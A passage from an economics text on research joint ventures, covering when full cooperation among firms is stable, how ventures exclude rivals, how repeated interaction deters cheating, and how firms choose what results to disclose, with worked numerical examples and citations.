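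It's less obvious why the remaining firms would break up when they could earn more by staying together. Chander works through an example that Eric Maskin used in 2003 to reach the opposite conclusion. Three players can produce 24 if they all cooperate. A pair can produce 12, 13 or 14, depending on the pair, and the player left out still gets 9. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets nothing. Maskin has the players form groups in turn and lets the first permanently refuse to join. The other two then have to cooperate without it. They get 10 and 4 while the first player gets 9, so the total is 23 instead of 24.

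Chander objects that the refusal isn't credible if the players can meet again. Suppose each of the three would get 8 under full cooperation. Any two of them would then get 16 together, more than a pair can produce alone. So when one player holds out, the other two do better to dissolve their group, get nothing this time and try again. The holdout sees that it won't get the 9 from holding out, so it joins. Chander shows that everyone ends up cooperating if groups form in this way and there is a division in the γ-core.

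The same calculation applies to the five firms at β = 1. After one firm leaves, each of the other four earns 370.2 by continuing and 316.3 by stopping. Stopping therefore lowers each firm's profit by 54 for one period, but if it brings the fifth firm back, each of them earns 55 more in every later period. Chander's proof assumes that players lose nothing by waiting, which he acknowledges isn't true of negotiations on climate or trade. The threat to stop is credible here if the four firms weight next period's profit at least about half as heavily as this period's and expect the fifth firm to return at once. If they doubt it will return, they are better off continuing.

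Chander's assumption that cooperation breaks down entirely when firms leave discourages them from leaving, but it doesn't stop four firms from shutting out the fifth. The fifth firm is already alone, so the assumption doesn't change what the four earn. Below β = 0.79, they still earn more than under full cooperation.

Payments between firms can't fully solve this either. At β = 0.6, excluding the fifth firm earns the other four an extra 70 each, or 280 in total, and costs the fifth firm 364, so it could afford to pay them to let it in. But one of the four could then be excluded instead, since any four firms can earn 1,982.6 together by excluding the fifth. Each firm belongs to four of the five possible groups of four, so giving every group at least that much would take a total profit of at least 2,478. Full cooperation produces only 2,128, so in Chander's terms the γ-core is empty. At β =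 0.5, the excluded firm couldn't afford to pay its way in, because it would gain 425.5 by joining and the other four would lose 520.

Chander also proves that an ordinary oligopoly always has a γ-core, and concludes that its firms will act as a monopolist unless the law prevents it. That result doesn't carry over to research ventures when spillovers are low. When some firms form a cartel, they produce less, which benefits outsiders. A research venture makes its members more efficient, which hurts outsiders unless enough of the research leaks.

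### How large a venture becomes

If full cooperation is unstable, a smaller venture may form instead. In the five-firm example at β = 0.6, four firms cooperate and refuse the fifth, and none of the four wants to leave. Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, studied such "entry-blocking" ventures with the same assumptions about sharing and leakage. She found that they usually contain fewer firms than would be best for society, which is all of them. Falvey and colleagues explain that in her model, a newcomer lets members share more information and costs but also becomes a tougher competitor in the product market. Beyond a certain size, the added competition hurts existing members more than the extra sharing helps them, so they stop admitting firms.

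The result also depends on how firms form the group. *Equilibrium Research Joint Ventures* (Lin, 2008) uses a procedure from a 1995 paper by Francis Bloch, in which firms form groups in sequence instead of all at once. A single venture forms, and it leaves some firms out unless research is cheap. It is larger than the size that maximizes each member's profit, but smaller than the best size for society.

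Firms left out of one venture can also start another. In *Endogenous formation of research coalitions with spillovers*, Yi and Shin (2000) allowed several ventures to exist at once and compared two membership rules. Under closed membership, each firm names the partners it wants, and a venture forms only among firms that name exactly the same list. No firm can join a venture without its members' consent, so a dissatisfied member can only leave to work alone. Under open membership, each firm chooses a venture and can join without the members' consent.

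Open membership tends to produce smaller ventures than closed membership does. When spillovers are high, members of a large venture do more research than members of a small one, and every firm benefits from it. In an industry of six firms, a member of a four-firm venture may therefore prefer to move to a two-firm venture, where it would do less research. The four may stay together if the pair can refuse new members, but otherwise the industry tends towards two ventures of three. Closed membership thus supports a more concentrated structure and more total research. With five or more firms, open membership may have no stable outcome under Yi and Shin's general conditions, because some firm always gains by moving. They needed a further condition on profits to rule out these cycles.

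Neither rule makes full cooperation stable. *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser, 2008), a literature review written for an international earth-observation programme, reports on Yi and Shin's simulations of up to nine firms with spillovers of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With five or more firms, an agreement among all of them was never an equilibrium. The stable range between 0.79 and 0.94 in the example applies to a different type of agreement. Yi and Shin's firms budget jointly, but the spillover is the same inside and outside the venture, as in the second row of the table comparing types of agreement, so a firm loses no knowledge by leaving. The simulations are therefore evidence about joint budgeting, and weaker evidence about ventures whose members share results that outsiders can't get.

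*Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998), an earlier version of the work, suggests that governments subsidise consortia for basic research with high spillovers, since free riding keeps firms away. Where exclusion is the problem, firms already want to join, and the existing members have to be persuaded to admit them. Heumesser describes a proposal by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco to tie the research agreement to another one that members value, such as a trade deal. Even with more competitors admitted, each original member must earn at least as much from the combined agreement as it would from the small research venture and a separate trade deal.

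### Agreements between pairs

So far each firm has belonged to at most one venture, but a firm can also have separate agreements with several others. Firm 1 can have an agreement with firm 2, and firm 2 with firm 3, while firms 1 and 3 have none with each other. *R&D Networks* (Goyal and Moraga-González, 2001) represents such arrangements as a network with firms as points and agreements as links. Linked firms share their results fully, and results leak between unlinked firms at a common spillover rate. Each firm sets its own research budget.

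*International R&D Collaboration Networks* (Song and Vannetelbosch, 2005) gives the profits for three firms, shown below for a − A = 100. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier example, because research costs half as much here.

| Spillover without a link | All three linked: each firm | Two linked: each partner | Two linked: the third firm | One firm linked to both others: the hub | One firm linked to both others: each of the others |
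|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 1,880 | 0 | 1,610 | 570 |
| 0.25 | 890 | 1,130 | 360 | 1,390 | 680 |
| 0.5 | 890 | 1,040 | 630 | 1,190 | 780 |
| 0.75 | 890 | 970 | 810 | 1,030 | 850 |

Whether the complete network, in which all three firms are linked, is stable depends on which changes firms can coordinate. If they can change only one link at a time, a test called pairwise stability, the network is stable at every spillover in the table. If two firms cut the link between them, the third would become the hub, and the two firms' profits would fall from 890 to 850 or less.

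But two firms could agree to cut their links to the third together and keep the link between them. Each would then earn between 970 and 1,880, and excluding the third firm is profitable at every spillover in the table. Song and Vannetelbosch therefore also test for strong stability, which allows any group of firms to change its links together. The complete network is not strongly stable. With no spillovers, the two partners drive the third firm out of the market and have no reason to let it back in. With a spillover of 0.25 or more, either partner would rather link to the excluded firm and become the hub, so no network is strongly stable. Song and Vannetelbosch argue that the stricter test makes sense for an oligopoly, where a few well-informed firms can coordinate. It also seems the better guide for any industry small enough for its leaders to talk to each other.

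Goyal and Moraga-González note that some firms can gain market power, or force rivals out, by choosing suitable partners, and that the resulting lopsided networks can be stable in the weaker sense. They also find that when firms are close rivals, an intermediate amount of collaboration gives the lowest costs and the highest welfare. In their model, firms set their research budgets separately, and each additional link weakens the incentive to do research. When firms sell in separate markets, this problem disappears and it is best for all of them to collaborate.

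More recently, *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks* (Hsieh, König and Liu, 2025) estimates such a model from data, letting firms choose both their partners and how much research to do. It finds that subsidising particular collaborations can work better than a uniform subsidy, with a welfare gain of up to five times the cost. In all the three-firm networks, the firms are equally capable. *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (2025) shows that the complete network can fail even the weaker test when some firms are much more productive than others.

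### The cost of coordination

The models above assume that running a venture costs nothing. Falvey and colleagues cite interviews about 18 research ventures related to car manufacturing, in which coordination was one of the main obstacles and got harder as groups grew. One participant complained of having to schedule meetings a year ahead.

Falvey and colleagues add coordination costs to the model by making each member's research more expensive as the venture grows, and assume that no knowledge leaks to outsiders. When coordination is costly, members do less research. Outsiders respond by doing more, and if the cost is high enough, outsiders earn more than members. The table gives their simulated venture sizes with no coordination cost and with a cost of research proportional to the number of members.

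| Firms in the industry | Equilibrium size, free coordination | Equilibrium size, costly coordination | Best size for society, free coordination | Best size for society, costly coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 30 | 16 | 11 | 21 | 23 |

With no leakage, the equilibrium venture includes only about half the firms in a large industry, even when coordination is free. Costly coordination reduces this to little more than a third. Coordination costs can't be the whole reason the best venture leaves some firms out, although Falvey and colleagues say these costs overturn the traditional result that the best venture includes everyone. In their own simulations, the best size is only 21 of 30 firms when coordination is free.

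In the five-firm example, the gain from cooperating is small enough that coordination costs could easily use it up. If working together doubled each member's cost of research, profit under full cooperation would fall from 425.5 to 336.1, close to the 331.2 that firms earn with no agreement at β = 0.8. If the cost of research rose in proportion to the number of members, full cooperation would yield 298.5, and all five would be better off without it. A small venture avoids much of this expense, which gives members a reason to keep out even firms they don't fear as competitors.

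### Choosing when to invest

In these models, all firms do their research at the same time, but in practice a firm might rush ahead of an agreement or wait to see what others discover. In *The Strategic Timing of R&D Agreements* (Marini, Petit and Sestini, 2011), two firms each announce whether they want to cooperate and whether to invest early or late. They cooperate only if their announcements match. Otherwise each invests alone at the time it announced.

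When spillovers and research costs are both low, a firm may prefer to invest alone and first, because a large early investment discourages its rival, which then does less research and sells less. In the two-firm model from the previous chapter, with zero spillover, whether moving first is more profitable than joint budgeting depends on the research cost, γ. At γ = 4, a firm that moves first earns 1,096, less than the 1,176 it would get from joint budgeting. At γ = 1.75, it earns about 1,327 by moving first and 1,273 from joint budgeting. Marini and colleagues conclude that an agreement can survive in such cases only if the firms invest together at the earliest date. If they plan to start later, either one can invest before the other.

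At high spillovers cooperation is profitable, although firms still have some incentive to invest one after the other. Spillovers do the most damage to an agreement when knowledge leaks mainly from the firm that invests first to the one that follows, because waiting then becomes very profitable. If the firms agreed to start immediately, each would have a reason to wait and learn from the other. Marini and colleagues find that the firms can still sustain cooperation by delaying their joint investment to the last date, when neither can wait any longer.

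## What stops a member from cheating?

A member can cheat by spending more or less on research than it promised. Nothing in the models prevents this when the firms deal with each other only once, but if they expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop cooperating with a cheater.

### Why a joint budget fails in a game played once

In the two-firm example with joint budgeting, each firm promises 7.25 units of research when β = 0.2. The last unit costs the firm $29 and adds $43 to its own market earnings, so it would like to do more than it promised. When β = 0.8, each firm promises 12.20 units. The last unit then costs $49 and adds only $33 to the firm's own earnings, so the firm would like to do less.

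A firm cheats by doing more research than agreed when the spillover rate β is below 0.5, and less than agreed when β is above 0.5. The profit function in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* (Amir, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) gives the cheater's most profitable amount of research when its partner keeps to the agreement.

| Spillover (β) | Agreed research | Cheater's research | Profit if both keep the agreement | Cheater's profit | Honest partner's profit | Profit without agreement |
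|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.25 | 11.66 | 1,207.7 | 1,239.7 | 1,144.5 | 1,176.5 |
| 0.8 | 12.20 | 7.78 | 1,355.0 | 1,390.9 | 1,283.9 | 1,320.0 |

The joint budget is not a Nash equilibrium, because each firm could earn more by changing its own research budget. If both do so, they end up at the separate budgets in the last column, where both earn less than under the agreement. If only one cheats, the partner that keeps to the agreement earns even less. Firms have no incentive to cheat only when β = 0.5, because the separate and joint budgets are then the same.

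### How repetition can sustain the agreement

Suppose the firms play this game every period, with no known end. Each keeps to the agreement as long as the other has. If either cheats, both return to separate budgets permanently. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. The threat is credible because separate budgets are an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by departing from them alone.

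Let C be the profit from cooperating, X the profit from cheating while the partner is honest, and N the profit without an agreement. The discount factor δ is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. A firm that always cooperates receives

C + δC + δ²C + ... = C/(1 − δ)

A firm that cheats now receives X once and N in every later period, which is worth X + δN/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

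C/(1 − δ) ≥ X + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (X − C)/(X − N)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. It is 32.0/63.2 at β = 0.2 and 35.9/70.9 at β = 0.8, both about 0.507. In each case the one-time gain from cheating almost equals the loss in each later period, so a firm keeps the agreement if next period counts for slightly more than half as much as this one.

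The two values match because of a symmetry in the model. With D = 4.5bγ, the critical discount factor for joint budgeting is

1 / [2 − D(2β − 1)² / (D − (2 − β)(1 + β))²]

This value is the same for β and 1 − β. In the example, it rises from about 0.50 near β = 0.5 to 0.518 at β = 0 and β = 1. Cheaper research makes cheating harder to deter. If γ is 2 instead of 4, the value at full spillover is 0.551 instead of 0.518.

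The 0.507 requirement applies to the discount factor over one period, which is the time it takes the partner to notice cheating and respond. If a firm gives next year's profit a weight of 0.9, the threat deters cheating as long as the partner responds within about six years. The discount factor also has to include the chance that the firms will still be dealing with each other. With the same weight of 0.9 and a response after one year, cheating is profitable if there is more than about a 44 percent chance each year that the relationship will end anyway.

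Less patient firms can sustain a smaller agreement. At β = 0.8, they could promise 10 units of research each instead of 12.20. That would earn them 27 of the possible 35 in extra profit, and a discount factor of 0.27 would be enough to sustain it. A badly chosen target requires more patience. Amir and colleagues consider a pact to do no research, which can raise profits when spillovers are low. At zero spillover in the example, this pact requires a discount factor of 0.948, because a firm that breaks it gains a large lead over a rival that has done no research.

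Full cooperation can survive the threats of exit and exclusion but still be vulnerable to cheating. In the five-firm example at β = 0.8, where it survives both, a member that secretly sets its own research budget while still receiving everyone's results earns 572 instead of 425.5. Deterring this requires a discount factor of at least 0.609, even if the whole agreement collapses as soon as anyone cheats.

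All these calculations assume that firms carry no knowledge over from one period to the next. In practice, knowledge from research lasts, so a firm caught cheating may keep much of what it gained. The threat would then be weaker than calculated.

### Why larger gains can be harder to protect

Kesteloot and Veugelers (1995) show in *Stable R&D Cooperation with Spillovers* that the most profitable agreements need not be the most stable. They model research cooperation as a repeated game and examine how spillovers and product competition affect the incentive to cheat.

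Large unintended spillovers, which are typical of fundamental research, make cooperation more profitable. But Kesteloot and Veugelers find that cooperation may be easier to sustain where spillovers are lower, as in applied research, because firms gain less by cheating. They limit this result to firms that sell substitutes. They also find that cooperation becomes more profitable and less tempting to abandon when members agree to share technology as well as coordinate their research.

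*R&D Cooperation and Spillovers* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 1999) explains why high spillovers make cheating more tempting and why deliberate sharing helps deter it. A firm can gain more by hiding its own expertise while absorbing as much as it can from its partner when spillovers are high. Deliberate sharing makes the threat of punishment harsher because the partner can stop sharing if the firm cheats.

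The two-firm example supports part of this argument. The table gives the critical discount factor for joint budgeting alone, and for full cooperation under two kinds of cheating. A cheater who only underspends does 6.72 units of research instead of the agreed 14.29, but still shares its results. A cheater who also withholds results receives everything from its partner, who gets only what leaks out anyway.

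| Spillover without agreement (β) | Joint budgeting only | Full cooperation, cheater underspends | Full cooperation, cheater also withholds results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.518 | 0.244 | 0.566 |
| 0.2 | 0.507 | 0.300 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | No temptation | 0.405 | 0.592 |
| 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

If members can't withhold results and little would leak otherwise, sharing makes cooperation much easier to sustain. At β = 0.2, it lowers the critical discount factor from 0.507 to 0.300. The cheater gains 108 in every row of the third column, but it loses more when sharing stops if spillovers are low. The example is consistent with Kesteloot and Veugelers' view that low spillovers can help sustain cooperation, but they emphasise a smaller gain from cheating, whereas the reason here is a harsher punishment.

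The last column shows, however, that if a firm can withhold results, it gains more by cheating when its partner shares openly, and this extra gain outweighs the harsher punishment at every spillover below 1. Sharing stabilises the agreement only if members can tell whether they are receiving the promised results.

### When partners can't see each other's effort

When a joint project fails, a lab can't tell from the result alone whether its partner held back effort or the research failed by chance. Punishing every failure would end agreements that nobody had broken, but members could safely shirk if partners never punished failure.

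*R&D cooperation and product market competition* (Cabral, 2000) studies two firms trying to discover a better technology that would benefit both equally. In each period, they set prices and decide how much research to do, without seeing each other's effort. They keep trying until they succeed. In the first version of the model, each firm either makes the effort or does not, and a discovery is much more likely if both do.

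For example, suppose that at monopoly prices each firm earns 200 a period with the old technology and 250 with the new one. Research costs each firm 100 a period. The chance of a discovery is 0.3 if both do research and 0.05 if only one does, and δ is 0.9. If both do research and charge monopoly prices, each firm's expected future profits are worth 2,095. A firm can raise this to 2,103 by skipping research for one period. Each firm would therefore skip research, even though each would get only 2,000 if they charged monopoly prices and neither ever did research.

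The firms can remove the gain from shirking by charging less until the discovery, then returning to monopoly prices. If they lower their prices until each earns only 186 a period before the discovery, a firm expects 2,056 whether it does its share or shirks for a period. A firm that earns less today has more to gain from the new technology, so it has a stronger reason to do its share. Cabral compares this to Arrow's replacement effect, in which a firm with high current profits has less reason to innovate because the innovation would partly replace those profits.

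Alternatively, the firms could keep prices high and agree that they might abandon the project after a failure. In this example, a roughly one-in-five chance of abandoning it after each failed period is just enough to stop shirking, and each firm's expected value is 2,070. The risk of a breakup helps prevent cheating, so the agreement can end even though neither firm has cheated. Cabral notes that this fits the finding that many research agreements dissolve in their first year, but that several other theories do too.

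If the firms could sign an enforceable contract on research effort, they would no longer need low prices to deter cheating. They would do the same research and charge higher prices until the discovery. Cabral calls his results possibilities that depend on particular parameter values, so they don't imply that research agreements usually lower prices.

Working together on several projects may also reduce the damage from bad luck. Yao and Zheng (2014), in *Feasibility, Stability, and Multiple Research Joint Ventures*, find that firms can make breakdowns after bad results less likely by linking their decisions across all their joint ventures. Yao and Zheng also find that the cost of keeping members honest doesn't rise with the number of ventures.

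### Why research partners may also fix prices

In Cabral's example, the firms use low prices to sustain research, but high prices can also sustain it by giving each firm more to lose. Yao and Zheng (2016) examine repeated cooperation with imperfect monitoring in *R&D Cooperation Between Impatient Rivals*. Firms that are patient enough can cooperate on research while competing for customers, but less patient firms can sustain research cooperation only by also colluding in the product market. Consumers can be better off when the law allows this collusion, presumably because the firms would otherwise not cooperate on research at all.

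The two-firm example, this time with budgets that both firms can see, shows how collusion on output can deter cheating on research. At β = 0.8, firms that set both research and output jointly earn 1,567 each. If one departed from its agreed research budget and the other responded by competing for customers in the same period, the cheater would earn at most 1,421. Its profit would fall immediately, so cheating on research would no longer pay at any discount factor.

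But the firms would then have to keep each other from selling too much. A firm that keeps its research promise but breaks the output agreement earns 1,813 for one period, and the critical discount factor is 0.498, only slightly below the 0.507 for joint budgeting alone. So in this example, collusion on output adds little stability when firms can see what the others do. The argument for it is stronger when research is hard to observe but sales are easy to observe.

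Research cooperation can also help firms fix prices. Cabral describes a 1995 model by Stephen Martin in which firms can enforce their research contract but have no contract on prices. A firm that undercuts the others can lose the research agreement as well as the high price, so firms with valuable joint research find it easier to collude.

Dollinger, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2023) reach a stronger conclusion in *R&D and Market Sharing Agreements*. In their model of how firms form groups, research alliances are stable only if some firms have also agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They suggest that a long-lasting research alliance could be a sign of such an agreement. Dividing up the market harms consumers, but stable research cooperation still leaves them better off than no cooperation. The model covers who joins which group rather than hidden effort, so it supports Yao and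 Zheng only indirectly.

Collusion may also lead to more research. In a model that follows research over time, Hinloopen, Smrkolj and Wagener (2016) find that colluding firms develop a wider range of early technologies, work on them faster and are less likely to abandon them. They conclude that collusion could raise total surplus. That possibility makes it harder to judge a research agreement by prices alone, but customers who pay more are still harmed.

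### When punishment no longer works

Punishment requires a future period in which to carry it out. If the two firms know that their tenth period together will be the last, neither can be punished later for cheating in it, so both will cheat. Because they will set separate budgets in period ten whatever happens in period nine, they have no reason to be honest in period nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. This doesn't happen when the firms don't know which period will be their last, as long as the relationship is likely enough to continue.

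A fixed ending can help, however, when firms are working on a single discovery and can't see each other's effort. *The free-rider problem and the optimal duration of research joint ventures* (Miyagiwa, Sissoko and Song, 2015) models firms that can make the discovery only together. In an open-ended venture, a firm that shirks expects its partners to keep trying, so failure means little more than a delay. As a fixed deadline approaches, failure becomes more serious because the firm may lose the discovery altogether.

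In a simple example, two firms work on a discovery that is worth 1,000 to each of them when it arrives, one period after the research. The chance of success in any period is 0.5 if both firms do their share and 0.25 if one shirks, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Doing its share costs a firm 150 but, in the last period, adds 0.25 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 225 to its expected gain, so the effort is worth making.

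In an open-ended venture, a firm that fails this period still has prospects worth 545. Its effort therefore adds only 0.25 × 0.9 × (1,000 − 545), or about 102, which is less than the effort costs, so the firm shirks. The firms can sustain effort in a two-period venture but not in a three-period one. If effort cost only 110, they could sustain it for three periods, so more expensive research requires a shorter venture.

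The deadline works here because firms gain from honest effort in the final period even without a threat. In the joint-budgeting game they don't, so a deadline removes their only reason to cooperate. Firms must also believe that the venture will end at the deadline, since partners who have failed by then would usually like to continue.

Miyagiwa and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,543 commercial ventures in Eureka, a European research programme that required members to state a duration before receiving subsidies. Ventures with higher monthly costs per member tended to be shorter, but the effect was small, and some recorded durations were actual rather than planned.

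A successful discovery can also make firms harder to punish for cheating. In the second version of Cabral's model, a discovery leaves each firm with a good profit even if its rival turns hostile. One of his examples is a new product so popular that both firms can sell everything they can make, so a price war is no longer possible. Firms that want to keep prices high before the discovery may then choose to slow their research, even if the research costs nothing, because success would remove the threat of punishment that stops them from breaking their price agreement.

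The danger is greater if one firm can win a prize so large that it no longer needs its partners. In the joint-budgeting example at β = 0.2, suppose cheating once gives a firm some chance of taking the whole market permanently. Alone in the market, it would earn 2,857 a period, compared with 1,177 after an ordinary punishment. With δ = 0.9, cheating is profitable if that chance is above about 1.6 percent. More patience hardly helps, because a patient firm also values the monopoly more. The threshold rises only to about 1.9 percent as δ approaches 1.

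## What changes when firms can keep results secret?

In the models so far, the spillover β is a fixed feature of an industry, but firms partly control it. They choose where to put their laboratories, whether their researchers speak at conferences, and what to tell a partner. Members of a research joint venture must therefore decide how much to share when some of what they share will reach outsiders, and whether to trust that their partners are sharing their best work.

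### Why competing firms hide finished results

In the two-firm example, the highest price any customer would pay is 100 dollars above unit cost. Suppose each firm has finished research that cuts its own unit cost by 10 dollars, and learns its rival's results only if the rival discloses them. The table shows what the firms then earn in the product market.

| What the firms do | A earns | B earns | Together |
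|---|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses | 1,344 | 1,344 | 2,689 |
| Only A discloses | 1,111 | 1,878 | 2,989 |
| Both disclose | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

A and B each earn more by keeping their results secret, whatever the other does, but together they earn the most if both disclose. This explains Poyago-Theotoky's result that only cooperating firms disclose anything. Firms in that model decide whether to disclose after the research is done, when disclosure can only lower a rival's costs.

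Cooperating firms don't always want full disclosure, however. Tesoriere (2008), in *A further note on endogenous spillovers in a non-tournament R&D duopoly*, gives an example in which they do best with minimal or unequal spillovers. To see how this can happen, suppose only A has done research, which cuts its unit cost by 80 dollars. If A keeps the results secret, it earns 7,511 and B earns 44. If A discloses them, each earns 3,600, which is 356 less in total. The pair would rather have one dominant firm, although B would want to be paid for agreeing to this.

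In Katsoulacos and Ulph's *Endogenous Spillovers and the Performance of Research Joint Ventures* (1998), firms that act separately share either all their results or none. A joint venture also shares everything when they would. When separate firms would share nothing, a venture shares some results but may withhold others to limit competition, and it may even close a laboratory for the same reason. The model distinguishes firms in the same industry from firms in different ones. A firm that loses no sales to the recipient has little reason for secrecy, which may explain some of the voluntary sharing.

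### Sharing when some of it leaks to outsiders

With only two firms, a venture has no outsiders to worry about. Atallah studies an industry of ten firms in four stages:

1. The firms form a single venture, whose members can refuse newcomers.
2. The members choose how much to share with one another.
3. All the firms choose how much research to do. Members maximise their joint profit, and each outsider maximises its own.
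4. All the firms compete in the product market under Cournot competition.

A basic share β of every firm's results reaches every other firm, whatever the firms decide. Members can share a further amount s with each other, up to the remaining 1 − β. Atallah reasons that a secret is more likely to get out when more people know it, so a fraction k of this extra sharing leaks to outsiders. An outsider therefore receives β + ks of each member's results. If β is 0.2, k is 0.5 and members share everything, outsiders receive 60 percent.

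In his simulation, members share everything when leakage is below a critical level and nothing when it is above. The basic spillover determines how much is left to share, but doesn't affect whether members share it. In Atallah's revised version, which drops the basic spillover and has firms choose sharing and research at the same time, the critical level for M members and N outsiders is

k (critical) = (M − 1)(N + 1) / MN

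This can be worked out from the effect of costs on output. Suppose each member has done x units of research. If they share all of it, each member's unit cost falls by a further (M − 1)x and each outsider's by kMx. Under Cournot competition, a member's output then changes in proportion to

(M − 1)(N + 1) − kMN

which is positive when k is below the critical level. Every additional bit of sharing has the same effect on output, so if the first bit is worth sharing, so is the last. Atallah concludes that partial sharing must have other causes, such as the cost of passing on results or technologies that don't fit together.

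For ten firms, the formula gives these levels.

| Members | Outsiders | Outsiders receive more than members when leakage is above | Members stop sharing when leakage is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.83 | never |

Larger ventures tolerate more leakage because each member learns from more partners and fewer outsiders benefit. Ventures with six or more members share even if outsiders learn everything. Even a pair facing a very large number of outsiders would share as long as no more than half of what they shared leaked.

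When leakage is between the values in the last two columns, members share their results even though this lowers each outsider's cost more than their own. Suppose there are five members, each has done 10 units of research, and leakage is 0.9. Sharing lowers each member's cost by 40 dollars, from the other four members' research, and each outsider's by 45 dollars, from all five members' research. In a ten-firm industry, a member's output rises by 10/11 of a unit for each dollar off its own cost and falls by 1/11 for each dollar off any rival's. Its own lower cost therefore adds 36.4 units, while the other members' lower costs subtract 14.5 and the outsiders' subtract 20.5. The member makes about 1.4 units more than if nobody had shared. Each outsider gains more, about 6.4 units, but withholding results to prevent this would leave the members worse off.

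Atallah points out that k can also represent betrayal, since a member that has learned its partners' secrets may trade them to outsiders. On this reading, a venture can keep sharing even when its members are quite unreliable. He also notes that leakage may grow with membership, which would count against large ventures. Suppose each member independently leaks 40 percent of what it knows. Total leakage would then be 0.64 with two members, 0.78 with three, 0.87 with four and 0.92 with five. Ventures of two or three members wouldn't share but larger ones would, because in this example the advantage of size outweighs the extra leakage.

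### Leakage and the size of the venture

Leakage also affects who joins. The table gives the size of the venture in Atallah's simulation for some of the values he tried.

| Basic spillover (β) | No leakage | Leakage 0.4 | Leakage 0.6 | Leakage 0.8 | Leakage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
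| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The venture tends to grow and then shrink as either number rises. As in the earlier examples, members exclude newcomers when few results leak, and outsiders prefer not to join when nearly all results leak.

All ten firms join in only 17 of the 121 combinations that Atallah tried. In each of those 17, between 80 and 95 percent of the members' results would reach a firm that stayed outside. This broadly matches the earlier ten-firm example, in which full cooperation was stable against exit and exclusion only at spillovers of about 0.90 to 0.95. Letting firms choose secrecy therefore doesn't make full cooperation much easier to sustain.

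At high leakage, some smaller ventures are stable because sharing would stop if anyone left. When β is 0.5 and leakage is 0.9, the venture has five members. If one left, the other four would stop sharing, and the firm that left would get only the basic spillover. With the costs and demand in Atallah's simulation, each member earns 7,499 and would earn 7,490 by leaving. An outsider earns 7,535 and would earn 7,512 as a sixth member, so it stays out. The gain from staying is tiny in this example, but it deters exit without members having to threaten punishment.

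Members would still prefer better secrecy. With no basic spillover, raising leakage from 0 to 0.8 expands the venture from six firms to ten, but each member does 70 percent less research and earns about 10 percent less. At full leakage, firms stop sharing, and the unit-cost reductions of all ten total 13 dollars, compared with 133 at a leakage of 0.9.

Atallah concludes from this that if a government requires a venture to disclose somewhat more to outsiders, members may admit more firms, but if it requires too much, they stop sharing. His simulation supports the second claim more clearly than the first. Total surplus is only 0.4 percent higher with all ten firms in the venture than with six firms and no leakage, and the total reduction in costs is smaller with ten. Research is expensive in the simulation, so even the collapse in sharing lowers total surplus by only about 2.5 percent, though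 more would be at stake in an industry that depended more on research.

### Using what others disclose

A firm may need its own expertise to use another firm's results. Economists call the ability to use outside results absorptive capacity, and a firm builds it partly by doing research. Suppose a rival does 10 units of research and 80 percent of it leaks, but a firm that does x units itself can use only a fraction x/(x + 10) of what leaks. A firm that does no research then gets nothing, while one that does 10 units gets 4 dollars off its unit cost instead of 8, so the effective spillover is 0.4.

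Leahy and Neary's *Absorptive Capacity, R&D Spillovers, and Public Policy* shows more generally that costly absorption lowers the effective spillover and makes a firm's own research more effective. In this example, one more unit of research cuts the firm's cost by a dollar directly and by about 20 cents more because the firm can use more of its rival's work. Leahy and Neary conclude that absorption weakens the case for encouraging research joint ventures, even those whose members share everything. In the example, full sharing would raise the effective spillover only to 0.5.

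Absorptive capacity also makes leaving less attractive. In the earlier five-firm example, leaving was more profitable than staying only if the spillover was above about 0.94, so a firm that lost even a tenth of the leaked knowledge by cutting back its own research would do better to stay.

Firms can also choose research that is hard for others to use. *Meet me halfway* (Kamien and Zang, 2000) lets each firm choose a research approach, which affects how much it can benefit from other firms' work. The economist Chankwon Bae distinguishes broad approaches, which firms have in common, from narrow ones, which are specific to a firm. Bae explains that firms may choose narrow approaches when results leak. A narrow approach protects a firm's findings but makes it harder for the firm to learn from others. This kind of secrecy is difficult to ban in a contract because a firm can hand over every result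 and still leave its partners with little they can use.

A joint venture can help by coordinating the research itself. According to *The complementarity of RJVs and R&D subsidies when absorptive capacity matters*, firms that only license results to each other may fail to choose complementary research paths when absorptive capacity is costly, whereas a joint venture can always do so. Some evidence suggests that membership helps in practice. *R&D spillovers through RJV cooperation*, which extends the method of Bloom and colleagues and accounts for firms choosing whether to join, finds that members absorb spillovers better and suffer less from product market rivalry.

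### Holding back the best work

So far we have assumed that members receive whatever their partners agreed to share. In practice, a partner can send weak results or second-rate staff. In the example mentioned earlier, some founders of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a US computing venture formed in 1982, hesitated to send their best researchers. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington suggest that these firms may have feared giving away more expertise than they received.

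A contract against keeping results secret is hard to write when the knowledge consists of skills and experience that nobody has written down. Mendi (2007) explains that firms can't make payments depend on the characteristics of such knowledge, and the law doesn't protect it as it protects a patented invention.

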